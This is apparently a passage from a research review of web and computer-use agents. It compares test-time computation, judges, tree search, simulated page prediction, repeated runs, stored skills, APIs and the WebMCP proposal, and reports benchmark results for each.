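Shlomov and colleagues also expected more computation to help little, and the tiny effect of reasoning effort in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results supports their view. But an agent can use computation in several ways during a task, and each corrects different errors.

| Use of the extra computation | Errors it can repair | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
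| Longer reasoning before each action | Overlooking something already in the model's input | Missing information |
| Several proposed actions, with a judge choosing | Occasional bad choices | Bad choices the model makes nearly every time |
| Searching or simulating what an action leads to | Choices that look good but lead nowhere | Wrong predictions about the next page |
| More steps or whole attempts | Missed clicks, early stops, wrong routes | Irreversible actions, tasks the agent always fails |

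### Is it better to think longer or to act longer?

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 3 12B agent on 62 WebArena tasks, allowing it up to 30 steps per task. The agent completed 14.8% of the tasks when it had to name an action immediately and 23.8% when it reasoned first, so some reasoning helped.

The team then tried three ways of adding computation. In the first, they told the model to wait and think again before acting, up to four times. In the second, they sampled three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most common one. In the third, they asked the agent to check again when it said it had finished, and it could then continue working.

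Checking again raised success from about 23% to at least 28%. With the same number of tokens, thinking again and voting each added less than three percentage points. Thinking again changed the agent's action only 15% of the time, and usually only reordered the subtasks. Voting helped the least, even though it used the most computation. This isn't surprising, because when a model is most likely to choose the wrong action, that action will usually win the vote.

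In one run, the agent stopped because an address book already showed the address it wanted. When the team asked it to check, it realized that the task was to change the address, and clicked the button to do so. Longer reasoning earlier in the run might not have caught this mistake, since the agent made it at the end.

The five-point difference is only about three tasks, though. Checking again also made the agent reason at a particular moment, so the advantage may come partly from timing. Too many checks made results worse because the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

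Shen and colleagues also trained agents to use extra steps by having the model learn from its own successful runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed after training with different step limits.

| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 throughout | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 throughout | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| 10 at first, rising to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

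A high limit from the start made the agent wander. In a smaller experiment, agents with a high limit had learned to associate going back and trying random links with success. The agent whose limit rose gradually learned to explore when it needed to. While looking for an apple pie recipe with enough good reviews, it ran into a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another recipe that gave no baking temperature, and returned to the list to find a third. It also wrote less reasoning per step as its runs grew longer.

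More steps didn't fix every kind of mistake. In one task, the agent had to find a software project from 2022. It noted that the project it had found was from 2021, then submitted it anyway.

### How much does a judge add?

A judge can pick a good proposal that comes up only once and would lose a vote. *GTA1*, published in July 2025 by a Salesforce-led team, describes an agent that uses a judge at every step. The planner reads the task, history and current screenshot and writes eight proposals for the next action. The judge, which can be the same model, chooses the one that best fits the task and the screen. If the action is a click, a grounder then locates the target. The planner writes its proposals in parallel, so the extra computation adds little waiting time.

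If each of $K$ proposals had an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance of having at least one good proposal would be

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each of eight independent proposals has a probability $p = 0.6$ of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.9%, so a perfect judge would almost always choose a correct one. The actual gain on OSWorld, with OpenAI's o3 as planner, was much smaller than this calculation suggests.

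| Proposals per step | 50-step limit | 100-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| 8 | 43.4% | 45.2% |

Using eight proposals per step added about two points, or seven tasks, the same gain as doubling the step limit. Either the proposals usually shared the same mistake or the judge often failed to pick a good one. The method helped a weaker agent more. With 32 proposals per step, UI-TARS-1.5-7B did better in 15 steps than in 100 steps with one proposal per step.

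Judging doesn't improve the grounder's aim, so the team trained that separately. Many earlier grounders had learned to reproduce the exact center of a target, which penalized clicks near the edge that would have worked. GTA1's grounder instead outputs a point $(x, y)$ and receives a reward for landing anywhere inside the target's box:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \text{ and } y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

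The model tries eight points for each description, and training favors those that score above the average of the eight. The team also threw out training examples whose recorded box didn't match any element that a separate detector found in the screenshot.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the simple reward worked best, and the 7-billion-parameter grounder trained with it got 50.1% right. Accuracy fell to 46.9% when the team also rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning first, and to 42.2% when they rewarded it for predicting the outline of the target.

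The team then combined two grounders with two planners on OSWorld-Verified, always with a judge and a limit of 100 steps.

| Planner | 7B grounder | 32B grounder |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | 63.4% |

The larger grounder scored 13.5 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro but added only about two points here. Changing the planner from o3 to GPT-5 added eight points. Since the judge also changed to GPT-5, some of that gain may come from better judging. On WindowsAgentArena, a similar test for Windows, all four combinations scored between 47.9% and 51.2%, and GPT-5 had no clear advantage.

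### Why can't an agent try things and go back?

GTA1's judge has to choose among actions before any of them has been tried. In tree search, the agent takes an action, has a model score the resulting page, goes back, tries another action, and continues from the most promising page it has found.

The hard part of search is returning to an earlier page. The search agent that Koh and colleagues built in 2024 did this by resetting a self-hosted website to its starting state and repeating the actions that led to the page. An agent can't reset a live site such as Amazon. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that submitting an order, creating an account or changing a privacy setting has effects that the browser's back button can't undo.

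Their agent, WebDreamer, imagines the results instead. It lists several possible actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each that remains, a language model describes how the page would change, and GPT-4o rates that outcome as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The agent averages several ratings and takes the action with the highest score:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

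Here $o_t$ is the current page and $\text{sim}$ is the predicted result of action $a$. In one example, an agent shopping for a disk can open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" in the search box. WebDreamer predicts the result of each action and opens "Electronics".

All the agents in the table used GPT-4o. The VisualWebArena results cover a subset of 233 human-verified tasks on self-hosted websites, while the other two tests use live websites.

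| | Acting directly | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena tasks completed | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Actions per shopping task | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per shopping task | 88 | 786 | 179 |
| Online-Mind2Web tasks completed (sample of 100) | 26.0% | not feasible | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live tasks completed | 20.2% | not feasible | 25.0% |

Tree search completed about six more VisualWebArena tasks than WebDreamer but took more than four times as long on the shopping tasks. On the live sites, WebDreamer gained 11 tasks in one test and 5 in the other. These gains are useful but uncertain because the samples were only about 100 tasks.

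Chae, Kim and colleagues had tested a similar idea a month earlier in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024). They first measured how much an agent would gain from knowing the results of its actions. GPT-4o picked the right action from a list of ten 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when the researchers also showed it the page each action led to. Many of its mistakes therefore came from not knowing what would happen next, but it still chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time when it could see the results.

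The models couldn't supply this knowledge themselves. Four leading models of the time were given a page, an action and two possible next pages. On average, they picked the correct next page 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test was demanding because the wrong page came from the same task and had similar wording.

The researchers then trained a small model to describe only what an action would change on a page. With its predictions, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 12.8% to 16.6%. Tree search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%, but it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for the agent that used the small model, and cost 6.8 times as much in model fees. Part of the extra cost came from the images that the search agent sent to the model.

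In both studies, the results depended on the quality of the predictions. Chae and colleagues found that an untrained model's predictions were no better than none. When they examined 50 wrong predictions by the trained model, 42% included things that wouldn't be on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Gu and colleagues found that predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one, because the model began to plan clicks on buttons that weren't on the page it had predicted.

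These results are for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may predict pages better, but they may also choose better without simulation, so the gain could be larger or smaller today. Developers are also still pursuing real search. *Agent Alpha* (2026) applies tree search to computer-use agents and criticizes the usual approach, where an agent only moves forward and can't go back to correct an error in time.

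### What if the agent attempts the whole task ten times?

An agent can also restart the task and keep its best run. *ReasoningBank* (2025), for example, has a model compare several complete runs and select one. The hard part is recognizing a successful run without knowing the right answer.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, found that how runs are compared made a large difference. In their method, a model compares the screen before and after each action, with the click marked and the area around it enlarged, and describes what changed. A judge then reads the summaries of all the runs together and picks one run. The table gives success rates on 361 OSWorld tasks.

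| Model | Average single run | Judge's choice from ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five runs each | – | 72.6% |

Scoring each GPT-5 Mini run separately with an adapted WebJudge and keeping the highest-scoring one gave only 50.4%, so most of the benefit came from comparing the runs. These gains are larger than the two points GTA1 got from eight proposals per step, although the agents differ. Choosing among complete runs lets an agent try another route when choosing at each step could leave it committed to a difficult one.

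The gains are still limited. The published figures imply that GPT-5 solved about 128 tasks in all ten runs, 159 in some but not all runs, and about 74 in none. An average run failed about 135 tasks, so more than half of its failures were on tasks that none of the ten runs solved. On the 159 tasks with mixed results, a run picked at random would have succeeded about 62% of the time, while the judge's choice succeeded 78% of the time. The judge's true accuracy was probably higher, since OSWorld's scripts sometimes reject valid solutions. When people reviewed the judge's 35 apparent mistakes, they confirmed only 12.

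The ten GPT-5 runs cost about \$7 per task before judging. The best of ten GPT-5 Mini runs did slightly worse than one average GPT-5 run. Extra computation has helped more than Shlomov and colleagues expected, but in this test using a stronger model helped more.

Extra computation during a task can be wasteful. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the separate high-level planner from an earlier version of their agent, its success rate rose from 48.8% to 57.9% and the time per task halved. They argue that current models can keep track of a short plan without a separate planner, and that the planner's subgoals can go out of date.

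Repeated attempts on live websites have the same problem as tree search. Ten runs need ten identical starting points, which are easy to create with copies of a virtual computer but not with a user's own accounts. Runs that share a shopping cart can interfere with each other, and if the task is to buy one ticket, the runs could buy ten.

### Does reasoning repair perception?

In eight of the 12 mistakes that people confirmed, the model that wrote the summaries had misread the screen, for example by missing a minus sign. More reasoning about the summaries couldn't have recovered the missing sign.

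*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning helps with different kinds of question. The test has 544 short questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar ones. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly in four attempts at each. The table shows how much higher 18 models scored on average with high reasoning effort than with low.

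| Type of question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Following restrictions on an answer | 28.5 |
| Sorting and ordering | 21.6 |
| Spatial relations between objects | 13.1 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Reading charts | 5.0 |
| Identifying colors | 4.9 |
| Following arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions with low effort and 97.5% with high effort. Its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, though it had room to rise further. Across all the models, errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

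Better models made a much bigger difference. At high effort, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.1% on vision. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because Kelly and colleagues had used Gemini 3.1 Pro and a few other models to find questions that models got wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an even larger weakness on a different set of visual tasks. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 wrote about 22,500 tokens per question and solved 9 of 85 questions, while people averaged 96.1%.

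Neither test involves operating a website, and the models in *Humanity's First Exam* had no tools. A web agent that misreads a price may be able to catch the mistake by zooming in, opening the product's page or noticing an unexpected total at checkout. These actions can give it new information, which more reasoning about the same image can't.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly with extended reasoning on the *AgentVQA* web questions, which seems to conflict with this. But those questions were multiple-choice, and some were about which action to take next, so the model could have improved by ruling out options or choosing better actions without perceiving the screen any more accurately.

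An experiment in *GTA1* supports that explanation. The team trained a grounder for phone apps with and without written reasoning, and both versions located elements about equally well in a standard test. In a live test where the grounder also received the task and the history of earlier actions, reasoning raised the agent's success rate from 39% to 44%. The reasoning probably helped the grounder interpret the planner's instructions, since it hadn't made the grounder better at locating elements.

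## Would knowledge of the website help more than a better model?

More reasoning can't give a model facts about a website it has never seen. Shlomov and colleagues suspected that a lack of such facts was what mainly limited agents, but the advice they tested didn't include any. Later studies have given agents knowledge of particular sites.

*EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) records how to find the European Central Bank's exchange rate between the euro and another currency on a given day. The agent opens the section on reference rates, then the page for that currency, and then sets both ends of a date range to the same day. Nothing on the bank's home page indicates that last step. The agent also has to check that it hasn't inverted the rate and, if no value appears, check whether the date was a business day.

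### What if the agent already has the right route?

Quan and Liu collected 50 such routes from solved tasks on 37 websites, mostly official sources of economic data. For each route, GPT-5 wrote a guide with the steps, notes about the site, ways to check the result and advice for when a step fails. The guides used placeholders for details such as the date and country.

They then tested gpt-5-mini on 100 new tasks that each matched one of the guides, with three runs per task. The matching guide raised success from 41.0% to 49.3% and cut the average run from about 20 steps to 16. This is close to a direct test of the hypothesis, because the guide gave the agent the right route every time. The agent still failed about half of its runs with the guide.

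With the guides, 46 of the 177 failed runs became successes, but 21 of the 123 successful runs became failures. Some results would change between any two sets of runs, so the guides may not have caused all 21 failures. The form of the knowledge mattered too. When the agent received a raw record of a successful run with the answer removed, it usually stopped early and succeeded only 7.0% of the time.

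In practice, an agent also has to find the right guide. When software picked five guides from the library for each task, the agent did about as well overall as it did with none. It did best on tasks that had a matching guide, but on the other tasks, loosely related guides made it do worse, which offset the gain.

### Learning routines from earlier runs

An agent can also write its own guides as it works. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model judges each finished run, extracts short routines from those that seem successful, and adds them to the prompt for later tasks on the same site. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then built on that routine to find the place's zip code.

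With GPT-4, this agent completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks. The best earlier agent without site-specific help from people completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when it read pages in the same format as this agent. An agent with 14 routines written by people completed 33.0%.

WebArena makes routines look especially useful because it generates many tasks from the same template, so a routine from one task may nearly solve the next. When Wang, Mao and colleagues kept only one task per template, the agent with routines completed 33.2% of the tasks and the one without them completed 20.5%. The gain was still large, but it shrank from about 20 points to about 13.

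In their Mind2Web tests on new subject areas, GPT-4 got 18.6% of steps right with MindAct and 35.5% with routines learned from the test sites. It still got 32.6% right with routines chosen at random from other subject areas, so most of the gain didn't require knowledge of the site. GPT-4 may have learned general habits from the routines, such as searching before filtering, and some of the gain may have come from the prompt, which differed from MindAct's.

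### Training on recorded work

Training can put this kind of knowledge into the model. In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained open models to predict each next step from the page's HTML and the earlier actions. They used recordings from Scribe, a company whose software turns people's work in a browser into written instructions. The recordings covered more than 250 web domains, including business software such as Salesforce and HubSpot.

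On WebArena, the agent had four stages: adding detail to the task, choosing an action, performing it and checking whether the task was complete. GPT-4o completed 34.2% of tasks when it handled all four. When a trained model with 7 billion parameters chose the actions, success rose to 51.3%, although the team hadn't trained it on WebArena. The 17-point gain reflects both knowledge of websites and practice in reading HTML and choosing actions, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

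The team also tested whether training or better reasoning helped more, using 500 recorded workflows held out of the training data. The trained 7B model picked the recorded element 47.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for GPT-4o and 22.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which was much better at reasoning than GPT-4o.

This is some of the best evidence for the prediction by Shlomov and colleagues, since the stronger reasoner gained only six points and the recordings included the kind of business software they had in mind. However, the test favored the trained model, because that model had learned from the same kind of recordings and the team scored the test offline, as on Mind2Web.

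### Why do agents fail when they have the right skill?

Several teams have stored routines as skills, which an agent can run as a single action after filling in details such as a search term. For *CUA-Skill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built several hundred skills for Windows programs, including browsers. Each skill can contain alternative paths for different versions of a menu or dialog box. The agent searches for a suitable skill and fills in the details. If no skill fits, it uses ordinary clicks and typing.

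On WindowsAgentArena, the skills raised GPT-5's success rate from 34.6% to 50.3%. But when the team reduced GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum, it completed only 33.3% of tasks with the same skills, about the same as without them. The library apparently helped little when the model did little reasoning about which skill to use and how.

In *WebXSkill*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem on the web. They extracted 591 skills from recorded agent runs on artificial tasks. Each skill contains a program and a written explanation of its steps. In "grounded" mode, the agent runs the program. In "guided" mode, it reads the explanation and performs the steps itself, so it can adapt if the page looks different. The agent sees only skills that suit the address and contents of the current page.

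GPT-5 completed 92 of 154 WebArena tasks without skills (59.7%) and 107 with them in grounded mode (69.5%). Some of that gain may have come from choosing several actions at once, because GPT-5 completed about 97 tasks when it was simply allowed to choose up to three at a time.

How the team prepared and presented the skills mattered as much as having them. When the agent had to search the whole library instead of seeing the skills for the current page, it completed 59.1% of tasks, no more than without skills. When the team didn't test the skills and discard those that failed to run, the agent completed 55.2%, fewer than without skills.

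The team then inspected the 47 tasks the agent failed in grounded mode. In 38% of them, a skill ran correctly and the agent went wrong afterwards. In another 36%, the agent didn't use a skill at all. The most common failure was completing the workflow but reporting the wrong answer. For example, a skill might search a shop's orders and sort them by date, but the agent still has to notice that the user asked only about canceled orders.

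The 36% of failures in which the agent used no skill are harder to interpret. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe them as cases where the agent ignored available skills, but it also used no skill in about 26% of the tasks it completed. The published rates imply that it succeeded on 72% of tasks when it used a skill and 62% when it didn't. Those were different tasks, so skills may not have caused the difference.

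Even so, the 38% shows that knowledge is not enough without judgement. In these runs, the agent had a suitable procedure and carried it out, but it still had to decide what to do with the result, which Shlomov and colleagues would call planning.

### Calling a site's functions instead of clicking

If an agent can call a function such as `search("blue kayak", sort="price")`, it doesn't have to find the search box, the sorting menu or any other element. This avoids most grounding, although the agent still has to choose the right function and values.

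In *WALT*, Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had agents build these functions by exploring websites. One agent demonstrates a feature of the site, such as search with all its filters. Another turns the record of that demonstration into a short program, replacing clicks with a web address where possible, and a third tests the program. The team measured the benefit on 234 tasks from a classified-ads site, with different models acting in the browser.

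| Model | Without functions | With functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The functions almost always worked, and GPT-5-mini needed 27% fewer steps, but its success rate rose by only four points, or about nine tasks. Functions built from human demonstrations of the features raised its success rate to 66.0%. In one failed task, the agent had to find the most expensive boat pictured on water and give it five stars. It found suitable listings, but it had no function for submitting the rating and couldn't do so reliably.

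Many sites have an application programming interface (API), which lets other software request data or make changes directly. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-4o agents on WebArena. The browser-only agent completed 14.8% of tasks, the API-only agent 29.2%, and the agent that could use both 38.9%.

In one task, the agents had to count a user's changes to a software project. The browsing agent opened the right list but ran out of steps while scrolling. The API agent needed three lines of code. It avoided a long route as well as many clicks, so the doubling of success doesn't measure how many failures grounding errors had caused.

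APIs also don't cover every task. In a sample of 100 tasks, 50 were impossible with the available APIs alone. Of the other 50, the API agent completed 33, called an API incorrectly in 11 and misunderstood the task in 6. When the team added 13 functions to the Reddit copy's original 18, the agent's success rate there rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared newer models in simulated shops, giving four models the same tasks through different interfaces. One agent browsed ordinary pages. Another called each shop's own functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. A third used NLWeb, which lets an agent send a site a question in ordinary language and receive structured data. The product scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses correct products or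 adds wrong ones.

| Average over four models | Browsing | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Finding a specific product | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Finding products from a vague request | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Finding the cheapest suitable product | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
| Seconds per task | 291 | 62 | 53 |

The function-calling agents were about five times as fast as the browsing agent, but they completed only five to seven percentage points more tasks. They did much better when the user named a product, but hardly better when they had to work out what would suit the user. Even the gain on named products may come from better search rather than from avoiding clicks, because the MCP and NLWeb agents had a search engine that matched meanings, while the browsing agent used the shops' ordinary text search.

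### Will websites publish functions for agents?

An agent wouldn't need to explore a site to discover its functions if the site's owner published them. WebMCP is a proposal for web pages to do this in the browser. For instance, a booking site could publish a function for choosing a date, so the agent wouldn't have to operate the calendar. Brosset (2026) describes WebMCP as joint work by Microsoft and Google at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards.

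WebMCP has so far been available in time-limited trials. Google (2026) invited developers to join one starting with version 149 of Chrome, and the invitation was still in its documentation in October 2026. At its developer conference, Google said that consumer brands were already experimenting with WebMCP and that its Gemini assistant in Chrome would soon support it. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page listed a trial ending on 17 November 2026. In *Intent to Experiment*, Chrome's developers planned to measure how often agents used the functions and how quickly they worked, and acknowledged that other browser makers might not adopt the proposal.

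Until most sites take part, an agent will still need to click. Results from WebArena suggest that it should use both APIs and a browser, since the agent with both beat the one with APIs alone by almost 10 points.

### Does the knowledge carry over to other sites?

Stored clicks transfer poorly because they refer to elements that exist on only one site. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) moved skills between pairs of sites and compared its own general procedures, such as filtering a list by price, with skills from SkillWeaver, an older system that stores references to particular elements. Agents completed 35.9% of tasks with the general procedures and 16.6% with SkillWeaver's skills. Transfer involving GitHub was weaker than most because its pages for discussing code work differently from a shop's pages. These figures compare two skill libraries, so they don't show how much either one improves on an agent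 without skills.

In WebXSkill's tests on WebVoyager's live websites, GPT-5 completed 71.9% of tasks without skills, 82.7% with written guidance learned for those websites, and 85.1% with guidance learned only from WebArena's copies of other sites. In this guided mode, knowledge of the particular site had no measurable advantage over guidance from other sites. As with the random routines in *Agent Workflow Memory*, the benefit seems to have come from general knowledge of how websites work.

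The result was less impressive on Online-Mind2Web. As scored by WebJudge, guidance from WebArena raised success from 61.3% to 68.0%, but GPT-5 reached 68.7% without any skills when it could choose several actions at once. Transferred skills may also make agents more efficient without helping them complete more tasks. *Beyond Domains* (2026) reports the same success rate as the best earlier agents, with 8–10% fewer model-chosen actions.

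A redesign poses a similar problem because it changes a site's layout but not its purpose. Prabhu and colleagues warn that their functions can stop finding the right elements after a major redesign, although a fresh agent can take over when a function fails. Written guidance should last longer because an instruction like "open the page for this currency" still applies after the link has moved.

### Is knowledge worth more than a better model?

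Four of these studies also tested a stronger model without the added knowledge. The table gives success rates, except in the last row, which gives the share of steps where the model chose the recorded element.

| Test and type of knowledge | Weaker model | With added knowledge | Stronger model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows tasks, skills | GPT-4o: 19.6% | 28.1% | GPT-5: 34.6% |
| Classified ads, functions | GPT-4.1: 34.9% | 36.4% | GPT-5-mini: 57.5% |
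| WebArena, guided skills | Qwen3.5-122B: 45.5% | 53.9% | GPT-5: 59.7% |
| Recorded browser work, training | Qwen2 7B: 6.3% | 35.0% | GPT-4o: 15.2% |

In the first three tests, the better model helped more than knowledge of the website, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Training on recorded work was the exception, but it changed the model itself and probably taught it much more than facts about sites. The size of each gap depends on which models the researchers chose, but the first three results are the opposite of what Shlomov and colleagues predicted.

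Added knowledge didn't help less as models improved, at least up to GPT-5. Chen, Li and colleagues' skills added 5.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 15.6 for GPT-5. Prabhu and colleagues' functions also helped the better models more. Stronger models are probably better at recognizing when a stored procedure applies and at finishing the task after using it, the stage where many of WebXSkill's failures occurred.

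That pattern can't continue on tests such as Online-Mind2Web, which the best agents have nearly solved without such a library. Added knowledge could still save time and money there, as the shopping experiment shows.

The knowledge hypothesis is therefore mostly wrong for popular public websites, where much of the useful knowledge is general and models can learn it in training. It remains plausible for private and specialized software, which the model may never have seen. Even there, knowing how to navigate the software may not be enough. According to InfoQ (2026), early adopters of WebMCP found that agents still needed accurate information about company policies, product rules and exceptions. For example, an agent that can approve expenses still has to know which ones it may approve.
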